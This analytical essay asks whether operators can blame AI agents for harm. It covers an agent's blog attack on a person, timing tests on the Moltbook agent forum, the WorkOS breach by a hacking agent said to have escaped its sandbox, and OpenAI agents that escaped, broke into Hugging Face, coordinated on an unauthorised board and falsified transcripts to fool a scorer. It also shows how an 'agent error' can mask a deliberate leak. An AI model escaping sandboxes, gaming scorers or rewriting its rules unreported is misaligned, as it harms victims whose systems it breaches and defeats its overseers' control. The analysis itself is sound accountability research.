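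The self-editing scenario looks more innocent. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to rewrite the file as it learns who it is, and some lines in Rathbun's version read more like AI prose than like the operator's. The operator cannot say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. The file required the agent to tell the user about any change, so either it didn't or the operator paid no attention.

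Even so, it was easy to predict that this agent might eventually publish something nasty about somebody, though nobody could have predicted that the victim would be Shambaugh. The operator let it rewrite its own rules, gave it a public blog, told it not to ask before responding to people, and did not read its posts before they appeared. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for responsibility, the operator is responsible. Even if a generous reader assigned a quarter of the 75 percent to a change of personality that no reasonable operator could have anticipated, the chance that the operator was blameless would still be below one in five.

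Shambaugh thinks the truth lies between the two autonomous scenarios: the operator wrote some of the provocative lines, the agent added or changed others, and the operator supervised it only loosely. As the victim, he has no obvious reason to go easy on the operator. But he had already presented the attack as the first of its kind, and it would have been less novel if someone had ordered it. He gives a directed attack a 20 percent chance, which could reasonably be higher because the strongest evidence for autonomy (the schedule and the prose style) fits a directed attack about equally well.

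The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Its reporter apologised and took responsibility instead of blaming the tool, so readers knew who had made the mistake. Rathbun's operator also apologised, but anonymously, which means nobody outside can question them or hold them to their account of events.

### Looking for humans in the timing of posts

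Before the attack, Rathbun had spent some time on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Posts there about machine consciousness, a new religion and the end of humanity made headlines around the world, and people soon asked whether the agents had come up with them on their own or humans had prompted them. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to answer this from the timing of the posts.

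OpenClaw agents on Moltbook have a "heartbeat": they wake every four hours or more, look at the forum, decide whether to post, and go back to sleep. A human can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore expected agents left to themselves to post at fairly even intervals, and human prompting to make the intervals uneven. The measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

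The standard deviation measures how far the intervals typically lie from their mean. If two agents each post five times in 16 hours, each has four intervals with a mean of 4 hours. The first agent's intervals are 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, which differ from the mean by −1, 0, 0 and 1. The average of the squared differences is 0.5, and its square root, about 0.71 hours, is the standard deviation. Dividing that by the mean of 4 hours gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.18. The second agent posts in a burst and then goes quiet, with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Its differences are −3, −3, −3 and 9, and the average of their squares is 27, so the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours and the coefficient is about 1.3.

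Li applied this to the 9,838 accounts that had posted at least five times in the forum's first two weeks, and excluded comments because agents often write them in response to others.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
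| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treats accounts below 0.5 (15.3 percent) as autonomous and those above 1.0 (54.8 percent) as human-influenced. The first agent in the example would count as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

Li checked the timing test against what happened after a security breach. Moltbook went offline on January 31 and reset every agent's login before returning on February 3, so a human had to reconnect each one. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that the agents with humans behind them came back first, and that the timing test therefore works.

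The check is weaker than it looks. Every agent needed a human to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the operator was paying attention, not that the operator told the agent what to post. The 36.9 percent also conflicts with the 54.8 percent that Li reports for the whole set. Elsewhere, the paper gives the opposite order of return, with the heartbeat agents resuming before the human operators did.

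The shutdown may have produced some of the irregularity. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, 13 times before the shutdown and 13 times after it. If the 68-hour gap counts as one of its intervals, its coefficient rises from 0 to about 1.9, which is irregular by Li's test. Even a 44-hour gap would give 1.4. Li describes removing intervals of less than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. If the gap was left in, it would affect exactly those accounts that were active both before and after the shutdown, probably including many of the early returners. Over shorter windows, Li found far more regular accounts: 47.9 percent in the days after the restart and 39.3 percent later. Short windows tend to make any account look steadier, as Li notes, but they also leave out the shutdown.

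### What irregular timing can and cannot prove

Irregular timing does not prove that a human gave an order. An agent can wake on a perfect schedule and still post unevenly, because it doesn't post every time it wakes. If it has a fixed chance *p* of posting at each heartbeat, independent of what it did before, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts is, over a long period, the square root of 1 − *p*. An agent that posts at one heartbeat in four therefore scores about 0.87, which is "mixed", without any human involvement. To score below 0.5, it must post at more than three heartbeats in four. Technical faults can raise the score further. Rathbun's *Week Two* reports that its inbox monitor kept hitting a credit limit, and such a fault could stop an agent from posting for half a day.

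Regular timing also doesn't rule out an earlier order. An operator can tell an agent on the first day to promote a certain product, then leave it alone, and the agent will promote it every four hours and get an excellent timing score. Li acknowledges that operators could also schedule their prompts. Four accounts on Moltbook posted almost a third of the early comments, and when more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four accounts to one human running a script, which would mean that a human was behind the most mechanical timing on the forum. However, their comments were more varied than one would expect from a single source.

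Li has no set of posts known to come from prompted or unprompted agents, so the test's error rate is unknown. That also makes the paper's claim that humans were behind most of the famous Moltbook stories uncertain. The first account to post an anti-human manifesto scored 0.88, in the mixed range. Li still classed the manifestos as probably human-seeded, because their share of posts fell to about a seventh after the restart. But posts about "my human" also fell, to about a quarter, and Li attributes that to a disruption of the forum's own topic suggestions. The manifestos' share could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to human seeding, such as waning interest.

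The test would not have settled the Rathbun case either. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day and found that it mostly followed the waking hours of American users, because so much of it was a response to them. Even a perfectly regular record would not rule out a single message from the operator.

Shambaugh cites Li's 54.8 percent in support of the theory that a human was pretending to be Rathbun. He describes it as an estimate that 54 percent of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots", though he adds that it may only reflect people prompting their agents. The figure is a share of accounts, not activity: of the accounts with at least five posts, 54.8 percent posted at irregular intervals. These 5,387 accounts are fewer than a tenth of the 55,932 that Li recorded. A human could have typed their posts, prompted an agent to write them, or had no part in them.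 Some humans may well have posed as agents on Moltbook, since a security hole let people post from any agent's account, but Li's test cannot show how many did. The figure therefore gives no reason to raise the 5 percent chance that Shambaugh gives to a human pretending to be Rathbun.

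## WorkOS: checking a claim that an agent escaped

In October 2026, a security researcher's AI agent copied customer records from the software company WorkOS. Unlike Rathbun's operator, who deleted the machine that might have backed up their story, the researcher gave WorkOS evidence, which the company used to confirm whose agent had been in its systems. WorkOS then told customers that the intrusion was unintended, but the evidence it describes cannot show that.

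### From attack to accident in four days

WorkOS sells login and user-management software to other companies. The breach affected an internal tool that its sales staff used to look up customers. Two bulletins, WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) and WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), give the order of events:

1. On October 25, the agent got into the tool for the first time, as far as WorkOS can confirm.
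2. On October 30, it retrieved records in bulk. After it had finished, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and WorkOS cut the tool off from the internet.
3. On November 2, WorkOS published its first notice and began telling customers.
4. Between November 3 and 5, a researcher contacted WorkOS, accepted responsibility and supplied evidence.
5. On November 6, WorkOS announced that the agent had escaped from the researcher's sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely.

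The agent obtained account histories, contact details for people at customer companies, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. WorkOS found no evidence that the agent had reached the login services.

In its first notice, WorkOS treated all this as an attack. It reported signs of an AI-assisted hacking framework and, under the heading "The rise of agentic attacks", linked to research by Wiz, Google and CrowdStrike on real intrusions. Two days later, Arghire (2026) grouped the company with other victims of hackers in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*.

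The framework was ARTEX, which people use for penetration testing, or breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researcher was using it to run cybersecurity benchmarks, standard tests of hacking ability. But *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) describes how quickly criminals adopted it too, and CrowdStrike has connected it to a campaign by a China-linked group against about 200 organisations. WorkOS therefore could not tell from traces of ARTEX whether it was dealing with a criminal or a researcher. It changed its account of the motive after somebody came forward with an explanation.

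### Matching the records

When WorkOS asked, the researcher handed over details of the agent's requests, their timestamps, and files or other traces that the activity had left behind. WorkOS's security team and an outside forensics firm compared these with WorkOS's logs and concluded that the researcher's claim of responsibility was true.

The comparison is a good test of whose agent it was. The November 2 notice did not mention October 25 or reproduce any of the requests, so someone who had only read the notice could not have supplied matching details. An impostor would have needed the real intruder's records and would have gained little by taking the blame. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, because WorkOS has not published it or named the firm, but there is no particular reason to doubt the result. WorkOS had also found signs of the framework before the researcher got in touch, so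 the evidence that an AI tool was involved does not depend on the researcher's word. Of the five explanations for the autonomy excuse, the one in which no agent took part is very unlikely here.

The other four remain possible. WorkOS's logs recorded requests arriving at its tool, which could have arrived whether the agent had escaped, the researcher had let it target any company it could find, or the researcher had named WorkOS as the target. Since the records would match in every case, the match doesn't support one explanation over another.

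It also does not show what happened to the data afterwards. WorkOS writes that the researcher "confirmed" having deleted the data and not shared it, but that confirmation comes from the same person who made the claim. A forensics firm could examine the researcher's computers and backups, but WorkOS does not report that anyone did. There may also be copies that the researcher cannot delete. If the agent ran on a model hosted by another company, the records it read would normally have passed through that company's servers. Customers therefore have good reason to keep following WorkOS's earlier advice to verify unexpected requests, even those that mention a real conversation.

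### Was it unintended?

WorkOS states as fact, without giving evidence, that the agent's contact with it was "unintended". Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) is more careful and attributes the escape story to the researcher, as relayed by WorkOS. It adds that WorkOS has not disclosed which model drove the agent or what safeguards the researcher used. Neither WorkOS nor the researcher has publicly explained how the agent left its sandbox.

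Some circumstantial evidence supports the researcher. People who steal customer records to sell them rarely identify themselves to the victim. Test agents have also escaped before, though rarely. After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July, the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that Anthropic found three cases, about one in 47,000 runs, in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems.

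However, coming forward is much better evidence against malice than against intention, and WorkOS doesn't distinguish between them. A researcher might deliberately point an agent at live companies out of curiosity, or to find a flaw to report, and be horrified when it copied thousands of records. That person would mean WorkOS no harm and have every reason to cooperate, but would still have intended the contact. The actual researcher also came forward only after WorkOS announced that it was investigating with outside help. They may have learned of the breach from that announcement, or may have already known and feared that the investigators would find them.

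Five days passed between the first access and the bulk retrieval. If a single run lasted that long, the researcher apparently left a hacking agent without effective supervision. If they started a new run in between, they had a chance to review the earlier one. WorkOS does not report which happened, or when the researcher first noticed.

Several records could test the claim, and most of them would be on the researcher's side.

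| Record | What it could reveal | Who else might have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| The task and list of targets given to the agent | Whether the researcher named WorkOS or allowed live targets | The company hosting the AI model |
| The sandbox's settings before October 25 | Whether the agent had a real barrier to get past | A cloud provider, if the researcher rented the sandbox |
| The agent's transcript for October 25 to 30 | Whether it took WorkOS for part of its test, and whether a human stepped in | The company hosting the AI model |
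| The times at which anyone opened the copied records | When the researcher knew | Possibly nobody |

WorkOS describes the evidence only briefly, so the researcher may have already given it some of these. Copies held by other companies would be stronger evidence than the researcher's own, which the researcher could have edited.

### The researcher's fault and WorkOS's

WorkOS admits four gaps in its protection. The tool was reachable from the internet when it should not have been. It accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for their own testing. It did not limit how fast anyone could request records. WorkOS's monitoring missed the intruder for five days. The company had moved most of its internal tools to a better-protected platform but had not yet moved this one. It concedes that with the missing controls in place, the incident "would have been mitigated or prevented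 entirely".

This admission is credible because it goes against WorkOS's interest. It also means the company would have been at fault whoever the intruder was. WorkOS owed its customers reasonable care with their data, and a criminal could have used the same gaps on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny, WorkOS has regularly tested its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX since November 3.

WorkOS's carelessness does not reduce the researcher's responsibility, because blaming one party more does not require blaming the other less. The researcher was the agent's operator and chose to run software built to break into computers. The sales manager in the invented case had to imagine that a helpful mail agent might attach the wrong file, whereas anyone who runs a hacking agent can foresee that it will hack the wrong system if it gets out. If foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for responsibility,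 the researcher is responsible even if the escape was real. If the researcher had to foresee the actual way out, responsibility depends on how good the sandbox was, and nobody has made that public.

The agent did the copying but, as software, cannot be blamed for it. This is easy to forget when WorkOS writes that the activity "wasn't the work of an actor with malicious intent" but of an agent that escaped. That wording replaces a malicious human with software and leaves out the possibility that a human was careless.

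### Everyone prefers an accident

The researcher benefits if people believe the access was an accident, since deliberately accessing another company's systems without permission can be a crime. WorkOS benefits too, because its customers will worry less about records that a researcher took by mistake and deleted than about records held by criminals, and a frightening breach would hurt a company that sells login security more than most. The customers would also prefer the accident to be the true explanation.

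The account could still be true. WorkOS also has a reason not to favor it, because a company that loses data to a runaway test may look less competent than one that loses it to skilled spies. But the victim of a leak normally has the strongest motive to challenge an excuse. The directors in the pump company would question their sales manager closely because they had lost something through her conduct. WorkOS, by contrast, benefits from the excuse and has presented it to the public as its own finding. The forensics firm is independent of the researcher, but WorkOS hired it, and the only finding about the researcher that WorkOS attributes to the firm is that the agent was the researcher's.

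### When the operator opens its records

In July 2026 OpenAI was in the researcher's position. While it was testing its models' hacking ability, agents built on those models left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. The agents copied some private data and code.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face could tell that an agent had acted but not whose it was. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and found the connection the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced it on July 21.

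The two companies worked out whose agents these were in much the same way as WorkOS later did. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had traced to its own agents.

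OpenAI then let outsiders read the agents' own records, which the WorkOS researcher is not known to have done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Under their instructions, the agents had to solve each exercise by using one specified weakness and would fail if they used any other approach. Many agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF."

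This is real evidence about intention, but it is not conclusive. If somebody at OpenAI had ordered the attack, some of those transcripts would probably contain traces of the order, and the agents would have had little reason to call the attack out of scope. However, OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR noticed no sign that anyone had redacted the transcripts. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. The agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, in what seem to have been small tests aimed at fooling an automated scorer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, the most direct record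 of what its staff wanted. OpenAI did not answer her question about it.

An order in a transcript may not have come from a human, either. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and some gave the others assignments. One agent had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. If the researcher's files contained an order to attack WorkOS, an investigator would still have to find out who wrote it.

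The transcripts also showed that OpenAI's first explanation was wrong. In July, OpenAI said that the models had broken in to obtain the solutions to their test. METR found that the agents could already produce the required answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI had no evident reason to lie, so an operator can be honest but mistaken about an agent's behaviour, and the WorkOS researcher could be too.

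OpenAI had reasons to favor the account of an agent acting alone. InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* reports that some commentators suspected talk of "rogue AI" was partly marketing for powerful models. But the records that support OpenAI's claim that no human directed the attack are also evidence that it supervised its agents poorly. A team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to the same kind of test and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI tightened its controls after an outage in early July and resumed testing on July 7, without the monitoring of agents' reasoning that it used elsewhere. It now estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was at least negligent. Whether it was reckless depends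 on how much the people who restarted the tests knew, and OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response had not understood how significant the agents' communication was.

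## The Signal chat leak: could an apparent error hide a deliberate one?

WorkOS's customers largely had to trust that the intrusion was an accident. The American public was in a similar position in March 2025, when it learned that senior officials had discussed coming air strikes on Yemen in a group chat that included a journalist. The White House called this a mistake and traced part of it to an automatic function on a phone. The case raises the question of whether someone could leak information on purpose and make it look like a technical error. The phone function was not an AI agent, but the same question applies to agents.

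### From an email signature to a group chat

The journalist was Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of the Atlantic, a magazine that President Trump despises. Mike Waltz, then Trump's national security adviser, had set up the chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that anyone can download. After the leak became public, the White House's information technology office carried out a "forensic review", and three people briefed on it described the findings to the Guardian. The Guardian's report also ran in The Irish Times as *How did the Atlantic editor get added to the White House Signal* (2025). The table adds details from Michigan Public's *The inside story of how a journalist was sent White House war* (2025) and from Goldberg's *The Pete Hegseth Exception*, written nearly a year later.

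| When | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Goldberg emailed the Trump campaign about a critical story, with his phone number in the signature | Goldberg |
| Around the same time | Brian Hughes, a Trump spokesman, received the email and pasted all of it, signature included, into a text message to Waltz | Campaign staff and Hughes |
| Some time later | Waltz's iPhone saved Goldberg's number under Hughes's name in a "contact suggestion update" | The phone, perhaps with Waltz's approval |
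| Until March 2025 | Waltz did not notice the wrong number | Waltz |
| March 11 | Waltz's account sent Goldberg a request to connect on Signal, which he accepted | Waltz and Goldberg |
| March 13 | Waltz tried to add Hughes to the chat and added Goldberg | Waltz |
| March 13 to 15 | The other members did not notice the stranger among them | The other members |
| March 15 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the launch times of aircraft and missiles, hours before the strikes | Hegseth |
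| That evening | Goldberg left the chat, which alerted the group, and nobody asked who he was | The other members |

Only one of these steps involved automation, and reports differ on how much the phone did by itself. One of the Guardian's sources described a function that adds an unknown number to an existing contact when it detects a likely connection. According to heise online's *US journalist allegedly in secret group chat thanks to iOS function*, the function only suggests adding the number. If so, Waltz must have accepted the suggestion, and a person acted at every step. The function estimates whose number it has found, but it cannot start a chat, choose the members or post war plans.

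The misfiled number also hid the mistake from Waltz more than from anyone else. The security expert Thomas Rid, cited by heise online, explains that Waltz would have seen Hughes's name in the chat while the others saw "JG". Any of them could have asked who JG was.

The phone explains at most why Goldberg was in the chat instead of Hughes, not why the launch times were there. *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth's Signal Use* (McBrien, 2025) reports the watchdog's finding that Hegseth broke department rules by sending nonpublic information from a personal phone over an unapproved app. If the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was the target, had seen his messages, they might have moved their people or countered the American aircraft, according to the inspector general's report as quoted in *Read the full report on Hegseth's use of Signal* (Klepper, Toropin and Finley, 2025).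 The White House itself had told officials to use Signal because it had no other way to exchange texts in real time across agencies. Nobody could have predicted that Goldberg would be added, but on an app open to anyone, somebody was likely to add the wrong person eventually. Of the five explanations, careless set-up is the closest match.

### Who or what took the blame

In a Fox News interview reported in Axios' *Waltz takes "full responsibility" for Signal group chat scandal* (2025), Waltz took "full responsibility" and said no staffer was to blame. But he also said he was trying to find out whether Goldberg had got in "deliberately" or by some technical means. Schneier on Security's *The Signal Chat Leak and the NSA* took this to imply that Signal was insecure and that Goldberg might have hacked his way in. Trump, however, blamed a lower-level employee on Waltz's staff.

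Waltz came closest to the autonomy excuse when he said that a number can get "sucked in" to a phone through somebody else's contact. Goldberg replied that phone numbers don't do that, and that his was simply in Waltz's phone (The Hill, *Goldberg pushes back on Waltz*). The later review partly supported Waltz, since it found a number saved under the wrong contact. But he gave his explanation before the review was finished, and he left out his own failure to check whom he was adding.

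### Suspicions of a cover story

Some people doubted that Goldberg had been added by accident. Pro-Trump influencers argued that officials had let him in for strategic reasons, and Michigan Public's *How pro-Trump media is covering the Signal leak* (2025) quotes one who called it "misdirection". The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *A DC whodunit* (2025) suggested that an anti-Trump aide or a hacker might have been responsible. Some social media users blamed Waltz's deputy, a theory PolitiFact called baseless.

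The Pixel Envy blog post *White House Investigation Implicates Siri Suggestions in ‘Signalgate’* raises a milder suspicion, that Waltz might have been one of Goldberg's sources and the story of the misfiled number might be a way to hide that. The blogger says there is no evidence for this and finds the official explanation plausible. Even if the suspicion were correct, Waltz could still have added Goldberg to the chat by accident and then lied about why he had the number.

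Waltz said he had never met or communicated with Goldberg, while Goldberg says they know each other and have spoken. The review did not settle the matter. Goldberg also writes that the White House chief of staff had Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump, examine Waltz's phone, and that Musk reported that Goldberg's number had not been "sucked in". This account is second-hand, and Goldberg doesn't identify his source. It may not contradict the review, because if Waltz accepted a suggestion to save the number, the phone did not add it by itself.

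The Washington Examiner piece calls the chance of adding a well-known critic of Trump by random error "minuscule". But a campaign that answers hostile stories passes around the contact details of the journalists who write them, which makes a critic easier to add by mistake than a stranger. Goldberg's number is supposed to have reached Waltz this way, and Goldberg guesses that seven or eight members of the chat had it.

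A small chance of an accident also proves little until we compare it with the chance of a deliberate leak. Anyone who wanted Goldberg to have the plans could have sent them to him privately. To leak them through the chat, that person would have had to add him from Waltz's account, to a member list that everyone in the chat could see, two days before Hegseth posted the launch times. Nobody has produced evidence of this, and an accident is much more likely.

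The official account still deserves some caution. On the day the story broke, National Security Council spokesman Brian Hughes said the council was reviewing how an "inadvertent number" had got into the chat, so the White House had settled on an accident before it investigated. Hughes's own text message turned out to be part of the chain of events that put the number in Waltz's phone. The inspector general was more independent, but asked whether Pentagon staff had followed the rules on Signal, not how the number got into the phone. A published examination of the phone could have helped a great deal by showing Hughes's text and when his contact card changed.

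### Planted leaks

Officials sometimes leak on purpose and disguise it, although they usually hide who was responsible rather than whether it was deliberate. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) studied how the United States government deals with disclosures of secret information to the press. He calls a disclosure a "plant" if the president or his closest advisers make or order it anonymously, and a "leak" if it has no approval. Many disclosures fall between the two, and he calls these "pleaks". For example, a department might tolerate a cabinet member's aide talking regularly to a reporter, without anyone clearing what she says.

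Pozen's main example of a plant also concerns Yemen. Newspapers, citing unnamed officials, described a secret CIA drone campaign there, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the White House authorised the leaks. Americans learned roughly what their government was doing and that Yemen had consented. Because the government had not officially confirmed anything, the White House could avoid follow-up questions, and Yemen's leaders escaped the trouble that an open admission might have caused them at home.

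This works only while readers are unsure where such stories come from. By 2013, American prosecutors had brought about a dozen cases against media leakers in the country's history. Pozen suggests that if they brought a dozen every year, ordinary leakers would become scarce and readers would assume that any remaining leaks were plants. Real leaks therefore make planted ones harder to recognize. Pozen compares this to a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player varies her moves so that opponents cannot predict them, as a tennis player does with the direction of her serves.

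An attentive reader can partly overcome this by asking whom a story helps. If it makes the White House look good, the White House is a reasonable suspect, however many other people are leaking. But that is only a guess about motive, and officials can keep denying that they leaked the story.

Other people's real accidents with AI agents could provide the same kind of cover for an operator who wanted to leak, and the operator would not have to arrange any of them. Pozen argues that the government tolerates leaks partly because its leaders benefit from the ambiguity, and a company could in theory tolerate unreliable agents for the same reason. Most companies would lose more than they gained, since an unreliable agent would also leak information they want to keep secret.

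Pozen also mentions officials who are afraid to leak information themselves, and who make it possible for subordinates to disclose it without instructing them to. An investigator would have even less to find than in the sales manager's case, where there was at least a loose instruction.

### Messages that one person understands and another cannot prove

A loose instruction has to get a result without looking like an order. The psychologist Steven Pinker, with Martin Nowak and James Lee, analysed this kind of message in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008). Their example is a driver stopped by the police for a traffic offence, who would like to offer a bribe but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt.

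If the driver says nothing about money, he gets a ticket whether the officer is corrupt or honest. If he openly offers a bribe, a corrupt officer lets him go and an honest one arrests him. A hint, such as wondering aloud whether they could settle the matter here, can do better than both. The corrupt officer takes the money, while the honest one may be fairly sure what the driver meant but cannot prove it in court, so he just writes the ticket. The hint works because a corrupt officer will act on a likely meaning, but a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt.

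When the sales manager writes "Get them comfortable with where our prices are going", the agent is in the position of the corrupt officer and the directors are in the position of the honest one. Her hint works only if the agent takes it as a reason to reveal prices and the directors can't prove that she wanted this. A human assistant could later testify about how he had understood her. The agent can also give an explanation, but it is much less reliable as evidence. However, a hint typed to an agent may survive word for word, unlike one spoken to an assistant.

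If the manager just wants the rival firm to have the price list, the firm doesn't need to know that the leak was deliberate, because the list is equally useful either way. But if she wants the rival to read it as an invitation to raise prices together, the buyer has to realise that the leak was deliberate, and an obvious "agent error" hides the invitation from him as well as from the directors. She would have to add some other sign, which the directors might find. A recipient can also easily misread an apparent error. Goldberg first assumed that the Signal chat was a hoax or a foreign intelligence operation. Blaming an agent is therefore better suited to passing on useful information than to sending a hidden message.

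### How suspicion should grow with repetition

A single convenient accident should make the directors only somewhat suspicious, but several in a row should worry them a lot. To see why, suppose that 5 percent of leaks through agents are deliberate, a made-up rate. If the directors know nothing else about a leak, they should put the chance that it was deliberate at 5 percent.

Suppose that accidental leaks help the operator one time in five, while deliberate leaks always do. A leak is then five times as likely to help her if she leaks on purpose. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, each helpful leak multiplies the odds that she leaks on purpose by five.

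| Helpful leaks in a row | Odds, deliberate to accidental | Probability of deliberate leaking |
|---|---|---|
| None considered yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| 2 | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| 3 | 125 to 19 | 87% |
| 4 | 625 to 19 | 97% |

After one helpful leak, an accident is still almost four times as likely as a deliberate act. After four helpful leaks, the manager would need a very good explanation to convince anyone that they were all accidents.

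The calculation assumes that an operator's leaks are either all deliberate or all accidental. If instead each leak had an independent 5 percent prior chance of being deliberate, the earlier leaks would not change the estimate for the latest one. Each of the four helpful leaks would still have a 21 percent chance of being deliberate, and there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one of them was. Real people are probably somewhere in between, since someone who has deliberately leaked once without getting caught may well do it again but can also leak by accident.

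It also assumes that the incidents are independent, meaning that whether one accident helps the operator has no bearing on whether the next does. That assumption fails when one uncorrected error causes several incidents. As long as Goldberg's number was on Hughes's contact card, anything Waltz tried to send Hughes at that number would have gone to Goldberg. Similarly, if the sales agent has a rival's address saved under a customer's name, it may leak to that rival four times because of one mistake. The four leaks are then hardly better evidence than one, and the right figure is closer to 21 percent than to 97. The directors should check whether the incidents have a common cause before counting them.

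The directors also have to decide what counts as helpful before they look at the results, because people can find a benefit in almost any leak afterwards. When Goldberg published most of the Signal messages, one influencer told his viewers that they made the Trump administration look "incredible and immaculate". If the standard is so loose that four out of five accidental leaks count as helpful, four helpful leaks in a row raise the probability only from 5 to 11 percent.

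A clever leaker could exploit the method. With these numbers, deliberate leaks always help, so a single unhelpful leak would clear her completely. She could therefore let her agent give away something harmless now and then, just as the tennis player sometimes serves to the less promising side.

Nobody knows the ratio of deliberate to accidental leaks, and it will change as agents do. If agents became more reliable and there were only four accidents for each deliberate leak, the first helpful leak would put the probability that it was deliberate at 56 percent. More reliable agents would therefore make the excuse less believable, even for operators who were telling the truth.

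### Whether deniability weakens deterrence

Suppose that leaking the price list is worth 10 units to the manager and that the penalty for a proven deliberate leak is 100. If the chance of proof is 20 percent, her expected penalty is 20, which is more than she would gain, so she keeps the list to herself. If blaming the agent lowers the chance of proof to 5 percent, the expected penalty drops to 5 and the leak is worth the risk. She expects to gain by leaking whenever the chance of proof is below 10 percent.

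The directors could restore deterrence at 5 percent by raising the penalty above 200, but then anyone they wrongly convicted would suffer twice as much. They could also raise the chance of proof, for instance by keeping logs of what people told the agent to do.

The argument omits the penalty a leaker can face even when nobody proves her intent. A manager who says that her agent leaked the list still looks incompetent for having set it up badly. Suppose she loses 6 in pay and reputation whenever the directors cannot prove the worse charge. Her expected penalty is then 5 percent of 100 plus 95 percent of 6, or 10.7, and the leak is no longer worthwhile. A modest penalty that she is almost sure to receive can therefore deter her even when intent is hard to prove. Liability without proof of intent would work in the same way.

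The penalty for looking careless depends on who you are. Waltz lost his post as national security adviser but soon became ambassador to the United Nations, which Goldberg considers a promotion. Hegseth was still defense secretary nearly a year after the leak and described the inspector general's report as a "total exoneration". By contrast, a military court sentenced a senior airman to a month of confinement, with a temporary cut in pay, for failing to protect health information from disclosure. Claiming an accident does little to protect people as junior as the airman. The deterrence argument is more worrying when it comes to powerful people, who can seem careless without much penalty.

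A manager will also find it hard to leak a particular document through an agent without giving it a clear order. If a vague instruction gets the right document to the right person only four times in ten, the leak's expected value to her falls from 10 to 4. That is less than her expected penalty of 5, assuming that a failed attempt is as likely to be proved against her as a successful one. A more specific instruction would work more often, but it would also be better evidence of what she wanted. The company is less protected against a manager who sends the email herself and then blames the agent, because she can choose the exact document and recipient. She only has to make sure that nobody can tell which of them sent it.

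The excuse also becomes less believable each time it is used. By the third helpful leak, the directors in the example would be 87 percent sure that the manager was leaking on purpose. They might not be able to prove it in court, but they could take away her agent or dismiss her. That risk does little to stop someone who needs only one leak, such as a manager about to leave for the rival.

Better evidence that a leak was deliberate will not deter leakers if the people who receive it prefer not to act. Pozen asked several American agencies for records of disciplinary action against people they suspected of leaking to the media. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found no such records, even though disciplinary action is easier to take than a criminal prosecution. Trump at first kept Waltz largely because he did not want to give the news media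 the satisfaction of forcing him out. If the directors punished only half of the deliberate leaks they could prove, even a 20 percent chance of proof would produce an expected penalty of 10, no more than the manager's gain.

### No documented case

There appears to be no documented case of someone leaking confidential information on purpose and blaming it on an AI agent's error. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful attempt would be recorded as an accident. Failed attempts should be easier to find, since a colleague might talk or an investigator might find the order to leak, and none seems to have become public. But few people have had agents with access to both secret files and outgoing mail for very long, so there has been little time for anyone to try it and fail.

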